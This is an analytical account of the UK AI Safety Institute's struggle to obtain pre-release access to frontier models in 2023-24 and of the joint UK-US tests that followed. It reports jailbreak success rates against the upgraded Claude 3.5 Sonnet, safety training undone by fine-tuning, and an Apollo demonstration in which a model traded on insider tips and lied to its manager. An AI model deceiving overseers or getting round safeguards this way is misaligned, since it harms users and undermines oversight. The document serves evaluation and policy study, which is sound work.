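Google announced its Gemini models in early December 2023, about five weeks after the summit, and soon had to decide whether to let AISI test one. Milmo (2023) reported in *Google releases new AI model with claim it can outperform ChatGPT* that the company was already discussing an AISI test of Gemini Ultra, the most powerful version. According to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, Google had delayed Ultra's release until the following year to finish its own trust and safety testing, which also left AISI some time to test it.

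By early February 2024 AISI had access to Gemini Ultra while it was still unreleased, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of a Financial Times story. So at least one company had given British testers an unreleased model within about three months of the summit. It isn't clear from these accounts how long AISI had the model, whether it could switch off the safeguards or what it found, all of which the testing statement had left open.

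### What a tester asks for

In October 2024, after about a year of testing, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) set out what it needed from developers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It wanted a helpful-only version of the model as well as the customer version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, guarantees that the developer would not log its tests, and enough time to finish and report back before launch.

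*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such requests into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. A developer can grant these to different degrees.

### The right version and enough time

Testers need a version close to the one the developer will release. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. It thought this left government testers open to a "bait-and-switch", in which they examine one model and the public gets another. This can happen without bad faith if a company keeps working on its model after handing over a copy. A tester can learn roughly what the model can do from an early version, but can't confirm how well the released version's safeguards work.

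With three weeks or less to test a model, according to Charnock and colleagues, testers can usually try basic prompting and existing question sets, but can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. AISI saves some time by designing and reviewing its tests and drafting the report before it receives a model, but testers still have to experiment with each model to find out how to get the best performance from it.

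AISI's own schedule from October 2024 shows how quickly the weeks add up. It planned three tiers of testing, with worrying or surprising results in one leading to the next:

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
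| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly a study of what people can do with the model's help | Several weeks |

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model would help a novice make a dangerous chemical, and the developer provides the model five working days before launch. AISI runs its automated questions and finds that the score for troubleshooting laboratory problems has risen from 50% to 70%. AISI's own scheme calls for manual testing after such a result, but the model goes on sale before that testing can start. AISI can report the higher score, but it can't tell the developer whether a novice would get any further toward making the chemical, and it has warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

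Now suppose the developer gives AISI the model eight weeks before launch. AISI completes all three tiers and finds that the model gives useful help. Two weeks before launch, the developer retrains the model, adds a filter for questions about chemistry and connects the model to web search. The filter might block the dangerous answers, or web search might make them more useful. AISI has tested a version that will not be released, so it needs the final version for at least a few days to find out what has changed.

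A longer test is therefore more likely to cover an outdated version. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the final one, but it considers the definition of "similar enough" an open question. This seems the best compromise for measuring capabilities, if AISI can repeat the quick tests on the final version. It works less well for safeguards, because a developer can add or change them in the last few days.

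The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly even in that period. Companies have often given testers much less time. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### What an ordinary interface can reveal

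If the developer provides nothing before launch, AISI has to test the public product. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of queries can leave too few results for reliable statistics. If a safeguard fails on average once in every 1,000 independent attempts, a tester limited to 500 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing it fail, and will more likely than not report that it held. It takes about 3,000 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

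Access before release usually means an API, through which a tester's software sends prompts to the model and receives its replies. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the prompts and replies. It is enough for question sets, red-teaming and many tests of agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessors as still having mostly the same access as the public, apart from a few limited pilots that give them deeper access.

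Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that testers need more than the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers. There are so many possible prompts that testers have to guess which are worth trying. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but testers can't prove that there are none from a finite number of good answers. Prompting is especially unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt.

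*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for testing through the ordinary interface. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that the method works on any model, however it is built, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. This is a good argument for testing safeguards this way, since most people trying to misuse a model will use the same interface. It is less convincing for testing a model's underlying abilities, because a determined attacker may eventually find a prompt that the tester missed.

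A tester who can turn safeguards on and off can measure what a model is able to do, and then how much of that ability each safeguard holds back. Testing only the helpful-only version, which runs without the safeguards, doesn't show how hard it is for a customer to obtain what the model knows.

Fine-tuning lets a tester look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. A tester who is not allowed to fine-tune a model may underestimate what it could do once someone else has fine-tuned it. Others will certainly be able to do so if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service.

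Deeper access includes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. A tester can use these to estimate how likely a rare dangerous answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Full access, called white-box access, also lets the tester study activations, the internal signals the model produces as it processes a prompt.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit of access to a model's internals with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A tester with an ordinary interface can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With deeper access, the tester can check whether the model's activations reveal if a user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics. The researchers accept that such methods are still imperfect.

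Companies reasonably worry about leaks. Outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size from the probabilities it returns, and with much deeper access they might reconstruct some of its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, or bringing testers to a secure room on the developer's premises. A developer could also give testers a mock model to write their tests on, then run those tests on the real one. Building these arrangements takes staff time, which is hard to find just before a launch. AISI's October 2024 list was more modest than Casper and colleagues wanted, since it included fine-tuning but not access to the model's internals.

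### Information, secrecy and results

A tester who knows what is in the training data can guess which dangerous subjects the model has learned. The tester can also check whether the data included the test questions, in which case a high score might reflect memory more than skill. AISI can also compare its test results with the developer's own. If the company's staff got much better performance out of the model, AISI probably used it badly.

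Developers can share such results without revealing much. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. This is better than nothing, but METR couldn't use it to find mistakes in OpenAI's tests.

AISI and the developers both have secrets to protect. AISI uses code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-release test, and shares information only with named staff. It also doesn't want developers to keep its questions, because they could use them to game later tests. A tester that fears this may hold back its best tests.

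Secrecy also keeps the public from learning which companies cooperate. When asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received several companies' latest models before release, a minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Both sides need to know who will receive the results, when, and what should happen next. In October 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell a company about a finding that might bear on national security.

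*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a much more formal system, in which an arbitrator would settle disputes over access and the company could challenge the findings but not suppress them. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company couldn't improve its result by withholding information. AISI had nothing like this in the winter of 2023–24. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that there is still little consensus on how testers should disclose results or how anyone should act on them.

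### The companies' questions of February 2024

In early February 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI to explain how long its tests would take, what feedback the companies would get and what would happen if it found a risk. Unnamed people close to the companies also urged AISI to work faster, and noted that the companies were not legally bound to change or delay a release because of its tests. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) is the fullest surviving account of the story outside the newspaper.

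The remark about the law was correct, but Gale overstated what the statement contains by saying the companies had signed commitments to submit their software to AISI and potentially change it if AISI found faults.

A government spokesperson replied that testing was "already under way, working closely with developers", and called access before release one of the summit's key agreements. The spokesperson said AISI would share findings with developers "as appropriate", and that if it found risks, the government would expect companies to take "any relevant action ahead of launching". Hogarth replied separately, claiming that the companies had agreed to government testing.

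This reply made the government's expectations clearer than the testing statement had, but it didn't answer the companies' practical questions. The spokesperson didn't say how long a test would last or what would make a risk serious enough to need action. The phrase "as appropriate" also left AISI to decide how much to tell a company about its own model.

The companies' questions were reasonable, since it's hard to plan a launch around a test of unknown length. Their request for speed is harder to assess. AISI was new, and inexperience may have caused some of the delay. But faster tests are usually shallower, and a company that wanted thorough testing could also have provided its model earlier. The Financial Times concluded that the episode showed the limits of using voluntary agreements to set the terms for such a fast-moving technology.

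### AISI publishes its approach

On 9 February, within days of the story, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) published a description of how it evaluated models. Testing before release would focus on misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. Within misuse, AISI gave priority to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks because the possible harm was so large. It chose areas where it could add the most value and where it or its partners already had expertise.

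The document includes examples of the work, mostly from demonstrations at the summit. To study misuse, the security firm Trail of Bits had experts divide a cyberattack into tasks and judge how well language models performed each one. They concluded that existing models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but they hadn't measured what novices could do without a model.

To study effects on society, AISI asked a model to suggest careers for fictional teenagers. For one who liked French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less well off.

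In the demonstration on autonomous systems, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built a simulated company in which a model traded shares. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal, but when a colleague gave it an inside tip while the company was in trouble, it traded on the tip about 70% of the time. It then frequently lied to its manager about the trade. AISI described the summit demonstrations as illustrations for a broad audience, not robust evaluations, so these figures are not good estimates of how models behave in ordinary use.

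A developer could have learned from the document which subjects AISI cared about and which methods it might use, but not how long a test would last or which versions of a model AISI needed. AISI's only statement about feedback was that it did not guarantee accuracy.

AISI also hadn't published any thresholds for deciding which results were dangerous and should lead to action. It reported in October that it had begun work on them. Without thresholds, AISI couldn't tell a company in advance what would count as a bad result, and the company could more easily dismiss one.

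### The Budget announcement

Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* on 5 February that AISI had started testing models from leading companies before deployment. In the Budget on 6 March, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, confirmed that AISI had carried out the first evaluations by any government of frontier models before and after release. According to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024), this meant that Britain had the world's most advanced capability for understanding how people could use AI safely. Being first is not good evidence of that, especially as the government did not publish the results or name the models.

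The number of unreleased models tested is also uncertain. The Budget release refers to "models", but in May the AI Security Institute (AISI) said the same announcement was about tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed". Both descriptions could be accurate if AISI had tested one model before release and others afterwards. Hogarth also used the plural in February, but he was describing work that had only begun. The evidence therefore supports at least one completed test of an unreleased model by March 2024.

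Neither the Budget release nor AISI's report in May identifies the model. Gemini Ultra is the obvious candidate, since AISI had access to it in February. The first technical results AISI published, also in May, came from models already available to the public.

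## Reports in 2024 that access fell short

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Michelle Donelan about the more sophisticated models that leading developers were about to release. He asked whether AISI had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether the developers had made any changes it requested. Donelan answered that AISI was the first institute in the world to test models both before and after deployment. She wouldn't say which models it had tested, because this was "highly commercially sensitive information", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). She said the government expected developers to act on any risks found, but didn't say whether any had.

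Two days later the news outlet Politico gave an answer to the first question, and it was mostly no.

### What Politico reported

Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without letting AISI test them first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models, and four people close to the matter said neither company had given AISI access to those models.

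The claim about Anthropic was more serious than those about OpenAI and Meta. Claude 3 was already out, so if Politico was right, AISI had missed its chance to test the model before release. OpenAI and Meta had not yet given access, but could still have done so. In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) used similar wording, summarising Politico as saying that the companies "had yet to grant access" to unreleased models.

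Other accounts were less careful. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all "failed to share their models" before deployment. It called this a strong signal that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. After readers asked what the companies had committed to, the newsletter revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. One commenter argued that the companies had broken the spirit of an informal agreement, but no specific written commitment.

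On 17 May the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested. The institute was relying on "recent reporting", presumably Politico's, so it is probably not an independent source. The four developers it referred to match Politico's four much better than they match the institute's own list of companies that had promised access, which included Microsoft and left out Meta.

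If the report about Claude 3 was right, the gap was important. The newsletter described Claude 3 as the most powerful language model then available to the public. AISI had promised at Bletchley to be ready for the models of 2024, and Claude 3 was among the first.

### Anthropic's reason

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He also said that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it.

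Some kinds of access were difficult to provide. AISI wanted a helpful-only version, fine-tuning and a guarantee that the developer wouldn't log its tests, and each of these takes work from engineers and probably lawyers. But it is much easier for a developer to give a tester an ordinary API connection to a nearly finished model. In an online discussion of Clark's remark, one person said that once a company has set up its systems, sharing a model takes the click of a button. The company mainly has to trust that the tester won't leak anything or damage its reputation without good cause.

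Anthropic had some experience of this, having already worked with ARC and, by its own account, with AISI's testers in 2023. So the difficulty might explain why AISI didn't get everything it wanted for Claude 3, but it doesn't explain well why AISI got nothing. Google had managed to share Gemini Ultra about a month before Claude 3 came out, but Google is a far larger company, and it had delayed Ultra's launch, which gave AISI more time.

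Clark's remark is also hard to reconcile with the tone of the testing statement. Anthropic had joined the other participants in acknowledging that rigorous assessment before deployment was "critical", but five months later its co-founder called government testing "a nice idea". He may have meant only that the practical problems were harder than people at the summit had assumed, and a short quotation in a news story may not fully convey his view.

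The statement made no exception for tests that are hard to arrange, but it set no deadline. So Anthropic broke no specific undertaking by releasing Claude 3 while it was still discussing the testing method with AISI. But unless another outside evaluator had tested the model before release, Anthropic fell short of the standard that external tests should take place both before and after deployment.

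### Meta's reason

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to AI companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". At an event in London in April 2024, he told Politico that Meta's "principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

The complaint about testing by many governments is reasonable. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session on testing. If each wanted a new model for three weeks and they took turns, testing would take 33 weeks, and the model might be out of date by the end. If they all tested it at once, Meta would have to support eleven teams and guard against leaks of an unreleased model from each one.

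The testing statement did not ask for this, because it gave the main role to a company's home government. Meta develops its models mainly in the United States, so Clegg's preference for the American institute fits the statement fairly well, and better than the idea many people took from Sunak's speech, that every company owed Britain access to its models.

But a relationship with the American institute meets the standard in the statement only if somebody outside Meta tests the model before release. In the quoted remarks, Clegg didn't say that the institute had tested Meta's new models or was about to. When the institute reached access agreements with developers later that year, Silicon UK's headline named OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta may have had an unannounced arrangement, but there is no public sign of one from that spring.

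The British and American institutes were already trying to reduce duplicate testing. Under a memorandum that their governments signed at the start of April, they would develop international standards for safety testing together (Parallel Parliament, 2024). In May the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it wanted a network of such institutes, which would make it "simpler for frontier AI companies to engage with countries" on testing. So AISI largely accepted Clegg's point. However, the memorandum couldn't yet solve Meta's problem. The two institutes had announced at least one joint test, but on a model that was already public, so a company couldn't count on a single pre-release test to satisfy both governments.

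The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gave a stronger version of Meta's argument, that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. This does not answer AISI, which had no regulations for Meta to comply with and was making a request that Meta could refuse. The relevant question is whether Meta had earlier agreed to give AISI what it asked for, and the evidence that it had is weak.

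Because Meta published its models' weights, AISI could download a model as soon as it was released, fine-tune it and study its internals without asking anyone. This was more access than any other developer usually gave AISI. But nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release mattered more for a Meta model than for one that ran only on its developer's servers.

### Secrets and delay

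The newsletter also mentioned two worries from people at other companies, that testing might leak intellectual property and that it might slow down releases.

The testing statement had no clause on how testers should protect a company's secrets, so a developer had good reason to want this settled before giving access. AISI's own precautions may not have reassured a company that had asked questions in February and received only a vague reply.

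The worry about delay is harder to reconcile with what the companies had endorsed. Any test before launch takes time, so a participant that calls such testing critical has presumably accepted some delay. A developer could also avoid most of the delay by letting AISI start on an early version while the developer ran its own tests. Competition makes this less attractive, because a company that waits for AISI may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the statement had no way of making all the companies wait equally.

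### Evidence that the report was wrong

AISI's progress report of 20 May, just before the next AI summit, in Seoul, came closest to an official reply. In it, Hogarth described "real engagement" and said that AISI would share more in due course.

This is compatible with almost everything Politico reported. A company that is discussing how to give access is engaging with AISI, and Jack Clark had said Anthropic was having those discussions. In the sentence before, Hogarth claimed only one completed test of an unreleased model. If AISI had tested unreleased models from two or three companies by then, he could have said so without naming them, and he had a strong reason to, because ministers from many countries were about to meet in Seoul. His wording is mild evidence for Politico's version.

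A participant in an online forum contradicted the Politico article more directly, writing that they had heard privately from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that it was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment. These insiders reportedly found it hard to say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

This account is weak evidence by itself, because it is second-hand and names neither the insiders nor the model. It is still plausible, because AISI shared information about each test only with named staff, so Politico's four sources could have been close to the matter without knowing about every company. That casts doubt on the word "only" in the claim about Google DeepMind, which would have to come from someone who knew about all of AISI's dealings.

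The forum account is less convincing for Claude 3. Once Anthropic had released the model in March, it no longer had to keep the model's existence secret and could have said that AISI had tested it. Instead, Clark told Politico how difficult such testing was. The insiders may have meant a model that was still unreleased when they spoke. If so, both accounts could be true, since AISI could have missed Claude 3 but had early access to a later model. Anthropic did give AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year.

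ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described a September 2026 decision as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. If this were literally true, AISI would have tested Claude 3 after all. More likely, the article counted from when Anthropic began sharing its models regularly. It was about a later model, and its argument did not depend on what happened in spring 2024.

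### Anonymous sources and official silence

The government refused to discuss almost anything about AISI's tests, flattering or not, so its refusal to deny the Politico report is weak evidence that the report was accurate. On 9 May Viscount Camrose, a minister in Donelan's department, told the House of Lords that AISI would publish findings where appropriate, taking account of proprietary, sensitive and national security information, according to Parallel Parliament.

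Eleven days later AISI published its first results, for five models. It called them red, purple, green, blue and yellow, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted, and described them only as the products of major labs. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI declined to say which companies had made them. The models were already on the market, so AISI wasn't protecting an unannounced product. Since the government wouldn't name even these models, it would have stayed silent about Claude 3 whether or not it had tested it, and its silence is very weak evidence either way.

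The companies' silence is a bit more informative, because they were freer to speak and had something to gain. A company that had shared a model could have corrected a damaging story after the launch. But it might have stayed silent to protect AISI's confidentiality, or because one correction would lead to questions about every later model.

Figures from later in the year don't settle whether access fell short. In *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, Hersey (2024) reported officials as saying in November that AISI had tested 16 models in the past year, one of them from OpenAI. They said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading", and that AISI wanted to work with more companies. The total seems to include tests both before and after release. AISI also wrote, before it changed its name in February 2025, that it had conducted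 "several pre-deployment tests". Both statements are consistent with access being narrow in April 2024 and widening over the following months.

Politico was probably right about Claude 3. It had several sources, and an Anthropic co-founder explained the problem on the record and, as far as he has been quoted, didn't deny it. Politico was probably also right about OpenAI and Meta on the day it published, but this is weaker evidence of what AISI saw before those companies' launches. Its least certain claim is that no company except Google DeepMind had shared anything.

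### The committee's finding

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on 28 May, days after Sunak called a general election, and addressed its recommendations to the next government.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had told the committee that nine leading developers agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing models before deployment "for the most extreme risks". The report's footnote lists ten names and cites the testing statement as the source for the agreement, but that statement is worded less strongly than Clifford's description.

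The committee wrote that it was "concerned by suggestions" that AISI had been unable to get access to unreleased models. It said this, "if true", would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. The committee had no evidence of its own, and relied on Politico's article and Donelan's refusal to name models in the Commons. Anyone who cites the committee as having found that companies refused access is therefore repeating Politico's report.

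It did ask for the information that would have settled the question. The next government should publish:

- which models AISI had tested before deployment, how it had tested them and a summary of what it found
- whether the developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change that AISI requested
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification

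The report says a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. The committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dropped the word "reported". In it, Greg Clark said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute", but no public text of the agreement says this.

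That is a problem for the plan to name companies. The committee was right to want publicity, which was more or less the only penalty available under a voluntary arrangement. But the government could hardly accuse Meta of breaking a promise it couldn't produce, and a company that felt unfairly treated might have stopped cooperating altogether. AISI could have avoided most of this by publishing, after each launch, the model's name and the dates on which AISI and the public received it. It could have done so without accusing anyone or revealing anything about an unreleased product. Unlike a list of refusals, these dates would also have shown whether AISI had weeks or only days for each test.

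### The government's response

Labour won the election in July 2024, so a different government had to respond to the committee's report. The committee published the response on 10 January 2025 as a special report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), more than seven months after the original.

When asked for names and details, the government replied that AISI was working with multiple developers but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon. *Governance of AI* by Wiggin, another law firm, adds that work was continuing on access agreements with developers for tests before and after deployment. Neither summary mentions a company that had refused, or any attempt to rebut Politico's account.

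Fourteen months after the summit, the government was still trying to secure agreements that Sunak's ministers had talked about as if they already had them. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which wouldn't by itself oblige a company to hand over a model. The stated purpose was to strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

Commercial sensitivity is a good reason for not discussing a model before its launch, since even confirming that a test is under way may reveal to competitors that a release is near, but it's a much weaker reason a year later. By January 2025 AISI and its American counterpart had published joint test results for named models, so AISI could evidently identify a model when the developer agreed. The government could have asked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for permission to say what had happened in spring 2024. If any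 of them had objected, it could at least have said how many unreleased models AISI had tested and how many it had asked for without success.

### Four models from spring 2024

Politico wrote of the "next batch" of models from OpenAI and Meta, which turned out to be GPT-4o and Llama 3. Meta released the first two Llama 3 models on 18 April, a day before the date the committee gives for the article. Politico's sources were probably speaking before that launch, or they may have meant a larger Llama 3 model that Meta was still training. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, more than three weeks after the article, which left time for at least a short test before release.

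In the table, "confirmed" means that the company or the government has said so publicly.

| Model and release date | Confirmed | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 8 February | AISI tested one frontier model before release by March, but did not name it | AISI had access before release (Financial Times, Politico) | Whether this was the model AISI meant, how long it had and what it found |
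| Claude 3, 4 March | Anthropic was discussing with AISI how testing before release might work | AISI had no access before release (Politico) | Whether AISI had asked for this model, and whether it was one of the five tested under colour names |
| Llama 3, 18 April | Meta regarded the American institute as its main partner | Meta had not given AISI access shortly before the launch (Politico) | Whether the American institute or any other government body tested it first |
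| GPT-4o, 13 May | Nothing about access for AISI | OpenAI had not given AISI access to its next models by mid-April (Politico) | Whether AISI received it in the weeks before the launch |

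## The joint British and American tests of late 2024

Britain and the United States agreed to test models together in April 2024, the same month that Politico reported companies were withholding models. Michelle Donelan and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum of understanding on 1 April. According to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan presented it as a way for the two institutes to follow through on the Bletchley Park commitments.

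The British government's note on the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists plans for a shared approach to evaluations, joint research, possible staff exchanges and at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The institutes would also share information, as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. The reference to contracts probably protected the companies, since AISI received unreleased models in confidence. The memorandum itself didn't give either institute access to a model.

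### The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes used the memorandum within three months. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, three and a half months after it had reportedly released Claude 3 without a British test. It announced in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that AISI had tested the new model before deployment and had shared the results with the American institute under the memorandum.

This reversed the roles in the testing statement. Britain, a country of deployment, tested the model, and the developer's home government received the results.

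Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called Anthropic's disclosure "a rare move" and said AISI was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind so far. If that was right, OpenAI had launched GPT-4o five weeks earlier without giving it to AISI, and Meta had also launched Llama 3 without giving it to AISI. This supports what Politico reported about both companies in April, although neither report named a source.

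It isn't clear how much access AISI had to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's model card, the technical document that accompanies a launch, described the model AISI tested as "near-final". A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the access was as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The model card also described techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal to the company. The commentator's inference is reasonable, but it relies mostly on what Anthropic left out.

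TIME later described the general terms that AISI and the companies settled on after the companies refused to hand over their weights. AISI would test models on the companies' servers. The companies would keep no logs of the tests and wouldn't ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, AISI's staff would not type classified information into the models. They asked about harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. His argument seems right for general laboratory skill, but weaker if a developer has removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data.

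AISI used this kind of test on Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people familiar with the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks.

### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August the American institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do research together on measuring and reducing risks.

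These agreements settled some of what the testing statement had left open. Each named the company that would provide the models and the government body that would receive them, and both companies publicly accepted that they would give access before release. But NIST's announcement doesn't define a "major" model, set a notice period or specify which version the institute would get. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums were also not legally binding.

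Britain benefited from these agreements without being a party to them. The American institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies "in close collaboration" with AISI. AISI probably had its own agreements by the autumn, because the first joint report refers to both institutes' agreements with leading AI companies. The report doesn't describe the terms.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

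On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Four weeks later the British and American institutes published their test results. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that this was the first time the institutes had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, is more than 40 pages long. The word "joint" in its title slightly overstates the collaboration. Each institute ran its own tests, though they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. Anthropic therefore had to support two testers, but could do so in a single round before the launch.

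The institutes had the model for "a limited period" and don't give the number of days. Their staff first ran practice tasks, checked the results for faults in their own prompts and tools, and corrected them. Then they ran the full tests. In most of these, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, the model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

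For comparison, the institutes ran some or all of the same tests on three models already on the market: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. This is a sensible way to judge a release, because a new model that does no better than existing ones probably adds little danger.

The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The table gives the main scores for cyberattacks and software. In the cyberattack tests, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

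| Test | Institute | Size | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (Cybench) | American | 40 tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | British | 29 tasks | 90% | 82% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | British | 14 tasks | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (MLAgentBench) | American | 9 tasks | 57% | 48% |
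| Software engineering | British | 6 groups of tasks | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | British | 6 groups of tasks | 47% | 35% |

Most of these differences are small. At the apprentice level, which AISI defines as one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, the upgraded model leads by seven percentage points because it solved five tasks and the older Sonnet solved four. The American institute found that the gap on Cybench was smaller than the measurement error. It also found no statistically significant gain over the older Sonnet on MLAgentBench, where 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% matches the best human result.

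AISI learned more about the model's weaknesses by helping it with tasks it had failed. In one of the harder tasks, Sonnet consistently found two of the three security flaws but showed no sign that it could exploit the cryptographic flaw, even with hints. In an easier task, the testers gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still couldn't write a working attack. A novice with the same hints would probably have been stuck as well, so these failures were fairly reassuring at the time.

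In biology, the American institute compared the model with PhD-level experts on 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well on reading tables. Its only lead was on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, where it did slightly better than the experts with programming tools but significantly worse without them. The institute tested skill at ordinary research, not knowledge of biological weapons. AISI also tested biology but didn't publish its findings.

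The safeguards did badly. AISI reused a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) that it had developed against the earlier Sonnet. The upgraded model complied with 78% of harmful questions from a public set at the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. A second attack, aimed at agents, raised compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. The American institute also got answers to most of its harmful requests by using variants of publicly available jailbreaks.

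The earlier Sonnet had complied almost every time with the first attack, which AISI had tuned to that model. AISI warned that an attack can work less well on a new model simply because it was designed for another, so the upgraded version's lower compliance is not clear evidence that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Another public attack worked better on the upgraded version than on the old one.

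The institutes acknowledged that they had tested a pre-release version in a narrow set of subjects, and had spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it. They expected ordinary users, who would have more time, to find better ways to use the model and get round its safeguards. They also noted that they had adapted their agent software mainly to Claude models, which may have lowered the OpenAI models' scores.

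### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. The report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. It compares o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

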